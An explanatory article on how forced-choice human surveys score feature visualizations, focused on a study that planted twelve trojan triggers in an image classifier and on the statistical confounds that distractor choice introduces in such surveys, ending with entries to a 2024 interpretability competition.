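# Forced-choice human surveys for scoring feature visualizations: how the tasks are built, what they measure, and their confounds

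## Feature visualizations and how a multiple-choice test scores them

A neural network that classifies images turns the pixels of a picture, layer by layer, into a label such as "goose" or "wallet". Each layer consists of many neurons, and each neuron outputs a number that depends on the picture. A unit is any part of the network whose response researchers can measure as a number. It may be a single neuron, a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the picture), a direction that combines several neurons, or the output for one label. A feature visualization is an image that researchers produce or select to show what a unit responds to. If a unit responds strongly to dogs' ears, its visualization should contain something like dogs' ears.

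Researchers want feature visualizations because the numbers inside a network mean very little to people. Other methods trace the paths that information takes through a network. According to *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), those methods locate the information, and feature visualization should show what it is. Researchers have tried to test whether it does so for human viewers by using surveys. They show people the images, ask a question and offer a fixed list of answers, exactly one of which is right. The visualization method's score is the share of right answers, which depends a good deal on which wrong answers are on the list.

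### How researchers make the images

The usual recipe starts from random noise. A computer runs the noise through the network, records the unit's response and works out the gradient, which is the amount by which the response would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the response, and repeats this many times. With x for the image and a(x) for the unit's response, one step is

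new x = x + η · ∇[a(x) − λR(x)]

Here ∇ is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the step size. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less legible, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Without the penalty, the results look like noise (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*), so researchers add constraints. Some penalize large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image during the process. Others transform the image slightly at each stage, so that the result has to excite the unit even after small changes. One of the most widely used constraints describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine (its Fourier representation), and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, which keeps fine grain from dominating the image. A more recent version, MACO,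 fixes the strength of each wave at the value found in a typical image and adjusts only how the waves line up.

Another method uses an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The researcher adjusts these numbers instead of the pixels, again step by step, to raise the unit's response. Nearly everything the generator can make looks like a picture of something, so the results are legible with almost no extra effort. But as Görgün and colleagues point out, no one can then tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator. For example, if a unit responds only to feathery texture and the generator can't make feathers without a bird, the viewer will see a bird.

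None of these constraints eliminates the artifacts. Görgün and colleagues describe visualizations that repeat the same motif across the whole picture, and others that contain features unrelated to the unit. They find that visualizations are harder to read for larger and more modern networks. Their own method takes a set of real images that suit the unit, records how strongly they activate the earlier layers, and adjusts a new image until its activations follow a similar distribution, instead of maximizing the unit's response. Background can still affect the result, because photographs that contain a bird's beak often contain grass, which activates the earlier layers but contributes nothing to the beak unit. They therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, which mostly removes the grass. They concede that every method they tried, including their own, has trouble with complex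 spatial arrangements.

### Why looking at the result is not enough

Borowski and colleagues list several reasons not to trust a feature visualization just because it is legible. Researchers introduced the constraints to make noisy images readable, and a more readable image is not necessarily more accurate. Published examples often come from hand-picked units, so the reader cannot tell how typical they are. Some units respond to several unrelated things, and a single image may show only one of them. An image that maximizes a unit's response can also leave out features that would produce a weaker response, say 70% of the maximum. Finally, people may be unable to see some of what a network responds to. Adversarial examples suggest this, because changes to a picture that are too slight for a person to notice can alter the network's answer.

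*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) raises a related doubt. A person may correctly recognize something in a synthetic image while the network is driven by another pattern in the image that the person does not notice. Only further testing can show whether the network is responding to what the person recognized.

Interpretations also depend on what the viewer already knows. Someone who knows that a visualization belongs to the output for "goose" will see a goose in feathery texture that someone without that knowledge may take for a pillow. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how interpretable they found a set of synthetic images, and the participants' impressions varied greatly. The paper also discusses the complaint that the field relies too much on intuition and too rarely tests falsifiable claims. A survey with right and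 wrong answers is one way to make such a claim. It replaces "this image shows what the unit responds to" with the testable prediction that people who see the image will pick the right answer more often than people who do not.

### The two questions

These surveys ask people one of two questions. One is which concept the image resembles. Casper and colleagues asked it about a network in which they had planted a fault. Participants looked at visualizations and picked, from eight options, the feature that triggers the fault. The options were small pictures in some questions and words in others. Seven were distractors (wrong options), and participants could not decline to answer, which makes this a forced-choice task. Asking about concepts requires an answer key. Nobody has one for an ordinary unit, because what the unit responds to is what researchers are trying to find out, but researchers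 who plant a fault know what triggers it.

The other question is which new image the unit would respond to. Borowski and colleagues showed participants reference images as the explanation of the unit, and between them two query images, which were new photographs. One query image activates the unit strongly and the other very weakly, and the participant has to say which is which. The researcher gets the correct answer by running both photographs through the network. This is what interpretability researchers call forward simulation, where a participant is given an input and an explanation and guesses what the network will compute. Borowski and colleagues deliberately took the query images from the extremes of the unit's range to let participants do as well as possible, so the scores are closer to an upper bound on how much the reference images help than to a typical figure.

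A person may be able to answer one question but not the other. They might match a striped reference image to a striped photograph without having a name for the pattern, or see that a visualization looks like a fork without knowing which of two kitchen scenes would activate the unit more.

Because surveys cost money, Casper and colleagues also ran their questions through CLIP. This model maps images and text into a shared space, which makes it possible to calculate how similar a picture is to a phrase or to another picture.

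The forced-choice format comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. If an experimenter asks "do you see the spot?", the answer depends on both the observer's eyesight and how readily they say yes, and the experimenter cannot separate the two. Hanover College's teaching page *Forced Choice* describes the most basic forced-choice experiment, in which the spot appears in one of two places or one of two time intervals and the observer has to say which. An observer who does not know must guess, which is why the choice is called "forced". Pelli and Bex, who write about measuring contrast sensitivity (how faint a pattern a person can still see), favour tasks with many alternatives. Such tasks minimise the effect of the observer's personal criterion on the result. With more alternatives, a guess is less likely to be right, so each answer carries more information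 and the experimenter needs fewer answers.

### From answers to a score

The chance level is the share of right answers expected if a person is equally likely to pick each option. With m options it is 1/m, which is 50% for two options and 12.5% for eight. Casper and colleagues give 12.5% as the random-guess baseline of their survey. The guessing rate is also 12.5% in the *Freiburg Vision Test ‘FrACT’*, an eye test in which a person names the direction of the gap in a small ring, out of eight possible directions.

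A raw score mixes people who knew the answer with people who were lucky. The standard correction for guessing separates them on a simple assumption: a fraction k of the participants know the answer, and all the others guess evenly. The guessers are right 1/m of the time, so the share of correct answers, p, is

p = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

The correction turns a chance-level score into zero and leaves a perfect score at one. If 49% of people correctly answer a survey question with eight options, the corrected score is (0.49 − 0.125) / 0.875, or about 42%. With two options, the same 49% would correct to −2%. The eye test's threshold of 56.25%, which is halfway between the guessing rate and a perfect score, corrects to exactly 50%.

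The formula doesn't account for partial knowledge. A person who can rule out four of the eight options and guesses among the other four will be right 25% of the time. If every participant did this, the corrected score would be 14%, as though one person in seven knew the answer and the other six guessed among all eight options. It is safer to treat the corrected score as a change of scale for comparing questions with different numbers of options than as the share of people who know the answer.

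Luck also limits what a small survey can establish. If 100 people guess evenly among eight options, 12.5 of them will be right on average, but the number will vary from one survey to the next. The probability that exactly j out of n people are right is

C(n, j) · (1/m)^j · (1 − 1/m)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Adding up the terms from j to n gives the probability of doing at least that well by luck. For 18 or more correct answers out of 100 this comes to about 0.07, and for 19 or more to about 0.04. Scientists customarily accept a 5% risk of taking luck for a real effect, so 19 correct answers is the lowest score that beats even guessing. Across a hundred such questions about four would still get there by luck alone, which is worth remembering when a survey tests many images at once.

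Casper and colleagues note that with 100 participants, the standard error of any of their percentages is at most 5 percentage points, a maximum reached when the score is 50% (√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05). The 95% interval for the 49% above is roughly 39% to 59%, or about 31% to 53% after the correction. If two visualization methods are each tested on a separate group of 100 people and have uncorrected scores near 49%, the scores must differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

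### Why people do not guess evenly

This arithmetic assumes that a person without information is equally likely to guess each option. That is reasonable in the eye test, because the eight options differ only in direction and few people strongly prefer one. It is less reasonable for a list of objects such as a strawberry, a fork and a donut, where one may be more vivid than the others, come first on the page, or happen to share a colour with the image.

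A more realistic model goes back to the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and his book *Individual Choice Behavior*, published in 1959. Batchelder (2012), in *Duncan Luce 1925-2012*, explains the part of it that matters here, the ratio rule. Every option has some positive strength, or attraction, and the probability that a person picks an option is its attraction divided by the sum of the attractions of all the options on offer. Writing v for attraction,

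P(option i) = v_i / (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_m)

When all the attractions are equal, every option is equally likely to be chosen, as in random guessing. The rule is still heavily used, especially in economics, where it is also called the multinomial logit model (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*).

The ratio rule also has a plausible psychological explanation. In an older theory by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each option evokes an impression whose strength varies at random around a fixed value, and the person picks the option that makes the strongest impression at that moment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that for choices among three or more options, the two theories coincide only if the random variation follows a double exponential distribution. With the bell curve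 that Thurstone used, the predictions for pairs of options are still virtually identical to Luce's. A survey participant who looks at a murky image, senses a faint likeness to each option and clicks on the strongest is doing roughly what Thurstone described, so the ratio rule should be a fair first approximation to that person's answers.

Suppose a visualization method has failed completely, and its output is noise that carries no information about the right answer. By accident, the noise is reddish and speckled, so it suits the correct option, a strawberry, three times as well as it suits each of the seven distractors. The strawberry has attraction 3 and every distractor has attraction 1, so the expected share of correct answers is 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. If 100 people guessed evenly among the eight options, 30 or more would be correct only about three times in a million, so the image easily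 passes the test. The correction for guessing gives 20%, as if a fifth of the participants had known the answer. Recruiting more participants makes the problem worse because they all see the same image. With 1,000 people, the score would still be close to 30%, but the statistical evidence that they weren't guessing evenly would be far stronger.

Researchers can measure the guessing rate instead of assuming it. They give other participants the same options, with images that carry little or no information about the answer, and record the share who answer correctly. A visualization has to beat this uninformative-image baseline before researchers can conclude that it informed participants. Borowski and colleagues included a version of this baseline in their experiment, a condition in which participants saw no reference images. That condition can detect whether people favour one option for its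 own sake, but not an accidental resemblance like that of the reddish noise. To detect that, researchers would need several actual noise images, since the next one might just as easily resemble a distractor.

Distractors can also lower a score. In a second invented example, the image does carry information, and the correct option fits it with a weight of 4. If each of the seven distractors has a weight of 1, the share of correct answers is 4/(4 + 7), or 36%. If the same image is shown with seven distractors that look more like it, each with a weight of 3, the share falls to 4/(4 + 21), or 16%.

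| Invented case | Weight of the correct option | Weight of each distractor | Expected share correct | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Noise that happens to suit the answer | 3 | 1 | 30% | 20% |
| Informative image, easy distractors | 4 | 1 | 36% | 27% |
| Same informative image, hard distractors | 4 | 3 | 16% | 4% |

The noise in the second row scores nearly twice as high as the informative image in the last row. With 100 participants, that informative image would reach the required 19 correct answers in only about one survey out of four. A single very hard distractor can lower the score as much as seven hard ones do. If one distractor has a weight of 15 and the other six each have a weight of 1, the weights still add up to 21 and the score is still 16%.

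A percentage from such a survey therefore depends on the answer options as well as the image. Casper and colleagues say their results may be sensitive to the survey's design, since they used only multiple-choice questions and only 12 planted faults. Borowski and colleagues note that the field has no absolute measure of how good an explanation is, so studies compare methods only with one another or with a baseline in the same study. This is sound practice, but the comparison still depends on the options. Suppose the correct answer is "fork" and two images look equally like a fork, but one also looks like a comb. That image will score lower if "comb" is an option, though the two will probably score about the same if it isn't.

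Luce deliberately kept the ratio rule simple and, as Batchelder notes, left out the similarity of the options to each other, the effects of context and the time people take to respond. Omitting similarity matters most for surveys. Yellott imagines a person choosing between coffee, tea and milk. If the host puts out several identical cups of each drink instead of one, the chance that the person takes coffee should stay the same, and under the ratio rule it does. But if the three drinks are equally attractive and the host adds only a second cup of tea, the chance of coffee under the rule drops from one third to one quarter, even though the extra tea gives nobody a reason to avoid coffee. In the same way, three distractors that are near copies of each other will take fewer answers from the correct option than the formula predicts, because they mostly take answers from one another. The percentages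 in the table are therefore much more reliable for the direction in which distractors push a score than for the size of the change.

### "None of these", and how sure people are

A forced-choice test gives the same score to a participant who clearly saw a strawberry and one who guessed it. A "none of these" option would let the second participant report that nothing on the list fits. In the reddish noise example, many participants would presumably choose it, and the 30% would shrink. The option would also help distinguish images that look like nothing from images that look like the wrong thing. Both produce wrong answers, but anyone trying to improve a visualization method would want to know which had occurred. Researchers could also leave the right answer off the list in some questions, making "none of these" correct. The share of participants who still pick a listed answer would show how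 readily they see a likeness that the image does not support.

A "none of these" option brings back the personal criterion, which psychophysicists adopted forced choice to keep out. Two people with the same faint impression of a strawberry may answer differently because one of them is bolder. A cautious group of participants would therefore make a visualization method look worse than a bold group would, even with the same images. The chance level is also no longer 1/m, because nobody can say in advance how often a person without information will choose "none of these", so the baseline has to be measured.

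A confidence rating avoids most of this because the participant still has to choose. In the experiment of Borowski and colleagues, each query image came with three numbers, from 1 for "not confident" to 3 for "very confident", and participants clicked one number under one image to record both their choice and their confidence. The forced-choice score and its chance level stay the same, and the researchers can look separately at how confident people were when they were right. Lucky guesses should get low ratings. People still differ in how readily they call themselves very confident, but that now affects only the ratings. Confident wrong answers deserve the most attention because they come from people the image has misled, and a plain percentage correct doesn't separate these answers from wrong guesses.

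## A survey asking people to identify a planted trigger

Casper and colleagues planted twelve faults in an image classifier so that their survey would have known right answers. Security researchers call such a fault a trojan. It has a trigger, the feature that sets it off, and a target class, the wrong label the network then gives. One of the twelve has a fork as its trigger and "cicada" as its target class, so the network often labels photographs containing a fork as cicadas. A good visualization of this trojan should look like a fork, and "fork" is the right answer in the survey.

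In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Stephen Casper said one reason for choosing trojans was that the answer is known, so guesses are easy to check. The host, Daniel Filan, had suggested other tests of interpretability tools, such as predicting whether a language model will be able to solve maths problems. Casper thought these had something in common with finding a trojan, since both involve using the tool to predict how a network will behave on data people have not tried. If they already had the data, he said, they could run it through the network.

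The survey counts the planted trigger as the correct answer, but the network may have learned a cruder version of it, such as anything red with pale dots instead of a strawberry. An accurate visualization would then show red with pale dots, and a participant who took it for some other red object would get no credit. Casper and colleagues guarded against one such shortcut, the sharp edge of a pasted patch, but they can't rule out others.

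In another respect, trojans probably make the task easier than real debugging. Casper and colleagues note that a network tends to learn a very strong link between a planted trigger and its wrong label, stronger than one would expect from an accidental fault. They also say it is unclear how much failing their test should count against a visualization method.

### Twelve triggers and nine methods

There are three kinds of trigger. A patch is a small picture pasted into a larger one. A style trigger repaints the whole picture in the colours and textures of another image, such as a photograph of jellybeans. A natural-object trigger is an ordinary object already in the photograph. Half of the patches and styles work only on pictures of one class. The strawberry, for instance, makes the model label a red wolf as a goose but should have no effect on a picture of a teapot. The last column gives the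 share of test pictures on which the trigger produced the wrong label.

| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any picture | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any picture | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any picture | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
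| Elephant skin | Style | Any picture | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any picture | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any picture | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any picture | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any picture | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

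In another version of the paper, Casper and colleagues wrote that all but one of the natural-object triggers worked at least 40% of the time, but the published table shows that only the donut trigger reached that rate.

They then produced images with nine methods. Seven come from earlier work, and the last two on this list are their own:

- TABOR, from the security literature, looks for a change to a picture that produces the target class, with penalties that keep the change small.
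- Fourier visualization of the output neuron excites the neuron for the target class and adjusts the image as a sum of waves.
- Fourier visualization of inner neurons does the same for ten neurons in the layer just before the output.
- CPPN visualization of the output neuron excites the target class's neuron too, but a small pattern-producing network paints the image, working out each pixel's colour from its position.
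- CPPN visualization of inner neurons uses that small network to paint images for the ten inner neurons.
- The adversarial patch method makes a square that pushes the network towards the target class wherever someone pastes it.
- RFLA-Perturb ("robust feature-level adversaries") makes such a patch with an image generator by adjusting the numbers inside the generator.
- RFLA-Gen retrains the generator itself, so that it can turn out a whole range of patches.
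- SNAFUE starts from patches made with a generator, searches about 265,000 existing images for those that the network represents most similarly, and keeps the ten that fool it best.

For each method, Casper and colleagues produced 100 images and kept the ten with the lowest loss, the number that the optimization tries to reduce. The loss is low when an image has the desired effect on the network. Choosing by loss prevented anyone from hand-picking images that happened to look like a fork, but it may also have lowered some methods' scores. An image can achieve a low loss through fine patterns that people do not notice, so the ten chosen images are not necessarily the ones people would find clearest. They may also be near copies of each other, giving participants little more information than one image would. Both explanations are guesses, and a second survey using ten images drawn at random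 from the 100 would test them.

### How the survey worked

Casper and colleagues ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined the images from all nine. Each went to 100 people, and nobody could take more than one. Someone who had seen an unmistakable fork in one survey might otherwise have recognized the right answer in another with worse images. The drawback is that every comparison between two methods also compares two different groups of people.

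Each survey had one question per trigger and an attention check with an unambiguous image. The researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed the check. They report 13 questions in the main text and 12 in the appendix, though both counts are meant to include the check. Since there were twelve triggers, 13 must be right. They also give every score as a share of 100 participants without explaining whether they replaced the people they excluded. If they did not, the groups were a little smaller and the margins of error a little wider.

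For each question, participants saw the ten images in a row. They were told that algorithms had made the images and were asked, "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" They didn't need to know anything about networks or planted faults. An engineer looking for a real fault would have more background knowledge but no list of eight candidates guaranteed to include the answer.

For the patches and styles, the eight options were pictures. For the natural objects they were words. Casper and colleagues wanted the distractors to be "moderately difficult", so they chose objects similar to the trigger in colour, in meaning or in both. The fork question offered these eight:

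car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet, stapler

Most of these are made of metal or belong in a kitchen, as the rule requires, but the fork is the only one with prongs, and the list contains no spoon, knife or comb. A participant who made out a few thin parallel lines on a stick had no other plausible option.

The donut question was much less forgiving. (The figure that lists the options labels this question "Wood Grain", evidently by mistake.) It offered:

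muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, Danish, pie, donut, croissant

All eight options are baked, sweet or golden brown, and several are round. Someone who recognized "something baked" in the images would still be guessing among all eight, whereas someone who recognized "a small metal object" in the fork question would be choosing among about three. The same rule for choosing distractors therefore produced lists of very different difficulty.

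### What people answered

Casper and colleagues published the overall scores below. The averages for the three kinds of trigger are calculated from their 120 individual scores, with four scores in each average. Random guessing would give 12.5% in every case.

| Images from | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
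| Fourier, output neuron | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

On average, no single method led people to the right answer half the time, and scores varied enormously between triggers. RFLA-Perturb scored 98% on the fork and RFLA-Gen scored 1%, although both make their patches with an image generator. On the strawberry, RFLA-Perturb scored 10% and RFLA-Gen scored 69%. The way an image is drawn matters as much as the unit it depicts. For the "bullfrog" neuron, 12% of participants chose the smiley emoji when shown the Fourier images, compared with 97% when shown the CPPN images.

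Every method did poorly on the style triggers. Averaged over the nine methods, participants chose correctly 14% of the time for styles, 33% for patches and 40% for natural objects. The highest score on any style question was TABOR's 45%, for jellybeans, though Casper and colleagues count TABOR among the failures. They do not explain in detail why styles were harder. One plausible reason is that most of the methods build something compact, such as a patch, while a style covers the whole picture and has no outline. However, Casper and colleagues relaxed TABOR's penalties for the style triggers so that it could alter the entire picture.

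The best score in the table, 49%, came from the survey that combined all nine methods, in which participants saw 90 images per question instead of ten. The best single method, RFLA-Perturb, scored 47%. On MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page, the organizers of a later competition gave 49% as their record without mentioning that it came from combining nine methods.

The combined result is thin evidence for the suggestion in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that methods which produce varied images may have an advantage. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 49% for the combined images and 47% for RFLA-Perturb is not statistically significant. On individual triggers, the combined images did better than RFLA-Perturb six times and worse six times. They never beat the best single method for a trigger. On the elephant skin, for example, RFLA-Gen alone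 scored 43% and the combination 4%. Knowing the best method for each trigger in advance would have raised the average to 72%. Combining the methods does protect against choosing a bad one, since the nine methods average only 29% individually.

### How many of the scores are luck?

People who guess would reach the threshold of 19 right answers about 4% of the time, so about five of the 120 scores would pass by luck alone. Since 58 passed, lucky guessing can't explain the results, though it could account for a few of the scores that only just passed, such as the 19% for the green star with the CPPN images of inner neurons.

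If participants had guessed uniformly at random, about three of the 120 scores would be 6% or lower, but 32 were. Five of those were zero, meaning no participant chose the right answer. Random guessing would also put about 112 scores between 7% and 18%, but only 30 were in that range. Participants whom the images did not help converged on the same wrong options, often in large numbers, and were clearly not choosing at random.

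If useless images can lead many participants to the same wrong option, they can also lead them to the right one by chance. In the extreme case, everyone who sees a given set of useless images picks the same answer. The whole group then has a one in eight chance of being right, and asking 100 people is no better than asking one. Over twelve questions, the chance of being right at least twice is 45%. TABOR's average of 18% is equivalent to 2.2 questions out of twelve, so luck could easily explain it on this assumption, even though it is about six standard deviations above the average expected from independent random guesses. The chance of being right at least five times is only about 1%. RFLA-Gen's 42% is equivalent to five questions and RFLA-Perturb's 47% to nearly six, so luck is a poor explanation for either, even on this assumption.

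### TABOR and the answers it did not earn

Casper and colleagues warn that a multiple-choice test can make a failed method look successful, because an image may resemble one option more than the others without resembling it much. They suspect that when participants had only useless images and still had to choose, their choices were uneven in ways that sometimes favoured the right answer. They name some of the style triggers and TABOR as likely cases. TABOR's images looked essentially like random noise to them, but the noise may have resembled the right option slightly more than the distractors.

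TABOR scored 47% on the strawberry, 45% on the jellybeans, 32% on the elephant skin and 28% on the jaguar, and no more than 15% on any of the other eight triggers. If people guessed at random, fewer than one in a trillion surveys would give a score of 47% or more. But under the ratio rule, the strawberry only needs to attract people about six times as strongly as each distractor to reach that score. A visualization that showed only reddish noise might be enough if the seven distractors were other colours.

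The survey also can't rule out that TABOR recovered the strawberry trigger's colour, though nothing else about it, and that participants sensibly used that colour to choose. TABOR adjusts its image until the network gives the wrong label, so if its noise for the strawberry is reddish, the redness may be there because the network responds to it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could show the strawberry options next to TABOR's images for some other trigger. If participants still choose the strawberry most often, its popularity has nothing to do with the strawberry fault.

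Casper and colleagues did not include a group that saw uninformative images, so no question has a measured baseline. The three methods they judged unsuccessful (TABOR and the two Fourier methods) give a rough substitute. On the jaguar question, these scored 28%, 30% and 35%, probably because a spotted coat matches almost any speckled image. The three methods with the best averages scored 1%, 4% and 11%. If the true baseline for the jaguar is near 30%, then the 22% for the adversarial patch and the 21% for the CPPN images of the output neuron are below what people would score with noise, even though both pass the threshold of 19.

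The strawberry trigger doesn't show this pattern. TABOR scored 47% on it, while the two Fourier methods scored 9% and 5%, so whatever helped TABOR there was specific to its images.

The software for both methods that depict inner neurons sometimes failed. In the few cases where all ten attempts failed, Casper and colleagues display a plain grey square. A participant who sees only grey squares can judge only from the answer options. If the survey included such squares, they provided a small, accidental baseline for uninformative images, but the survey's designers did not analyse them that way.

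### What could have lowered the scores

The explanations in this section are mostly inferences from the survey's design and the published scores. The paper reports only the share of correct answers. A count of how often people chose each wrong option would settle several of these points.

The donut question is the clearest case in which the distractors probably lowered scores. RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE scored 61%, 86% and 45% on it, against 99%, 100% and 96% on the sandwich question. The donut fault was the more reliable of the two, so if anything its trigger should have been easier to recover. The sandwich's distractors were also all food (salad, pizza, omelette, spaghetti, stir fry, nachos and waffle), but they look quite different from one another, and a person can tell spaghetti from a sandwich even in a poor image. The donut's distractors share its colour and often its shape,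 which may be all that a poor image shows. Because the images differ too, the comparison only suggests that the distractors mattered. A fair test of their effect would keep the donut images and change the distractors.

An accurate image can also lead people away from the trigger, because the trigger is only one of the things that produce the target class. The "bucket" neuron responds to apples because of the planted fault, but it also responds to buckets. An image made to excite it may therefore show a bucket, and a participant who sees one will reasonably choose "bottle" from the apple question's options (bush, bottle, lettuce, apple, goat, berries, clouds, shoes). An engineer who knew that the network was misclassifying images as buckets could ignore the bucket and look for what else was in the image. The participants didn't know this, so the survey may underrate these images as tools for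 experts. With the CPPN images of the bucket neuron, 69% of participants still chose the apple.

To guard against this problem, SNAFUE discards any candidate image for which the network ranks the target class among its ten most likely labels. Casper and colleagues found in separate experiments that this filter can fail. When they searched for images that would make the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. They describe no similar filter for the other methods.

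The way the inner neurons were chosen also put their images at a disadvantage. Casper and colleagues ran ordinary pictures through the network, doubled the output of one neuron at a time and kept the ten neurons that raised the response for the target class most. Ordinary pictures rarely show a goose and a strawberry together, so this procedure will favour neurons that help the network recognize geese, and these may have little to do with the strawberry. Casper and colleagues attribute the poor results to the network probably recognizing a trigger through several neurons acting together, and to images of separate neurons bringing in features unrelated to the fault. They conclude that depicting inner neurons works less well than depicting the output neuron. Only the CPPN images support this, averaging 24% for inner neurons and 37% for the output neuron. The Fourier images averaged 12% for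 both, which is too poor a result to show which neurons are better to depict.

Triggers that work only on one class of picture seem to be harder to find. Across the nine methods, the smiley emoji and the clownfish, which work on any picture, average 43%, while the class-specific green star and strawberry average 24%. This gap would be expected for the four Fourier and CPPN methods, which create an image from scratch, without the wolf or wallet that the trigger also needs. The other methods could build their images on pictures of the right class. Even so, the CPPN images of the output neuron scored 73% on the green star, the highest of any method, so the trigger could be found without the wallet. With only two triggers of each kind, the difference could also be due to the objects themselves.

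The unreliability of the natural-object triggers is a less convincing explanation for low scores, because people did best on those triggers and worst on the styles, which worked between 82% and 100% of the time. A fork produced the wrong label in only 31% of test pictures and a donut in 43%, whereas every patch worked at least 92% of the time. A weaker link between trigger and label should leave less for a visualization to find, so low reliability may have lowered the natural-object scores somewhat, but it plainly didn't determine the overall results.

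Some low scores reflect real failures of the method being tested. Casper and colleagues reran SNAFUE with the real patch triggers included among its candidate images, so it only had to select them. It placed the true trigger in its top ten for two of the four patches. It missed the trigger for the other two, and better distractors in the survey would not have changed that result.

### Pictures for some questions, words for others

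The survey used pictures as answer options for patch and style triggers, but words for natural-object triggers. If the natural objects score differently from the others, the cause may be the kind of trigger or the kind of option, and the survey results can't be used to tell which. Separating the two would have required a picture version and a word version of each question, shown to different people with the same images.

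Participants can match a visualization to a picture by colour and texture without knowing what either image shows. When the options are words, they have to recognize something in the visualization first, or at least imagine how a fork, for example, would look in it. Picture options should therefore lead to more accidental correct answers for vague visualizations, and also more accidental wrong answers when a distractor shares the trigger's colours.

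The scores of the three weakest methods are consistent with this. On the picture questions, TABOR and the two Fourier methods passed the threshold of 19 right answers in 9 of 24 cases. On the word questions they passed in none of 12, and their highest score was 17%. All four of TABOR's suspicious successes came with picture options. However, these methods may really have recovered a little colour and texture from the patches and styles and nothing from the natural objects, so the pattern only suggests that the format affected the scores and does not show by how much.

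The word options probably don't explain why people scored higher on the natural objects, since they should then have raised scores for all nine methods. The advantage comes entirely from RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE, which average 76% on the natural objects and 40% on the patches. The other six methods average 22% on the natural objects and 30% on the patches. A likelier reason is that RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen use a generator that makes realistic pictures and SNAFUE uses existing images, so all three produce recognizable food far more readily than the others do. If so, people's high scores on sandwiches and apples partly reflect what the generator and the image collection already contained.

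## The same survey used as a competition

After the 2023 survey, its designers invited other researchers to beat the 49% that the nine methods had reached together. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It had two challenges, both about the network from the original survey, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies images and contained the planted faults.

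For the first, each entrant submitted ten images, or ten items in another medium such as text, for each of the twelve published triggers. Under the rules on the MIT CSAIL page, the organizers would check the code and then show the material to 100 participants, who would answer the eight-option questions. The entrant with the highest score would win $4,000.

The second challenge was to identify four more natural-object triggers, which the organizers had planted in the same network and kept secret. They were a spoon (target class "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag"). Entrants knew the target classes and that the triggers were ordinary objects, but they had no list to choose from. They could use any method and had one guess per trigger. Everyone who correctly named a trigger got a share of $1,000.

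### The four featured methods

Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, is closest to the usual method. It adjusts the pixels directly to excite the output for the target class, with only a light penalty on fine grain and some random shifting and turning of the image. It also rewards differences among the images in a set, in the hope that some will show the trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow found that simply maximizing the response brought out the ordinary features of the class and obscured the planted one. They therefore changed the objective, which they say only partly solved the problem.

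TextCAVs produces words instead of images. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, take a word and calculate how strongly the network's response for a class depends on it:

sensitivity = g · h(t)

Here t is the vector that CLIP assigns to the word. The linear map h is trained to convert CLIP's vector for a picture into the network's own activations for the same picture. The gradient g is the rate at which the response for the class changes with those activations. A high sensitivity means that moving the activations slightly in the word's direction would raise the response.

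For the "bucket" class of an ordinary network, the top words include "diaper pail", "watering can" and "flower pot". In a trojaned network, such words could easily keep "apple" out of the top words. For the competition, Angus Nicolson therefore ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean network was, and submitted the top five for each class. He got the candidate words by prompting a language model for words similar to each class name.

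FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), by Hayden Moore, David Shriver and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, has three stages. The first makes a patch that pushes the network towards the target class, with a penalty if the patch looks like that class. In the second, a program based on CLIP writes a caption for the patch. The third gives the patch and caption to a diffusion model, a network that can make a rough picture more like the pictures it was trained on. The result looks much more natural than the original patch.

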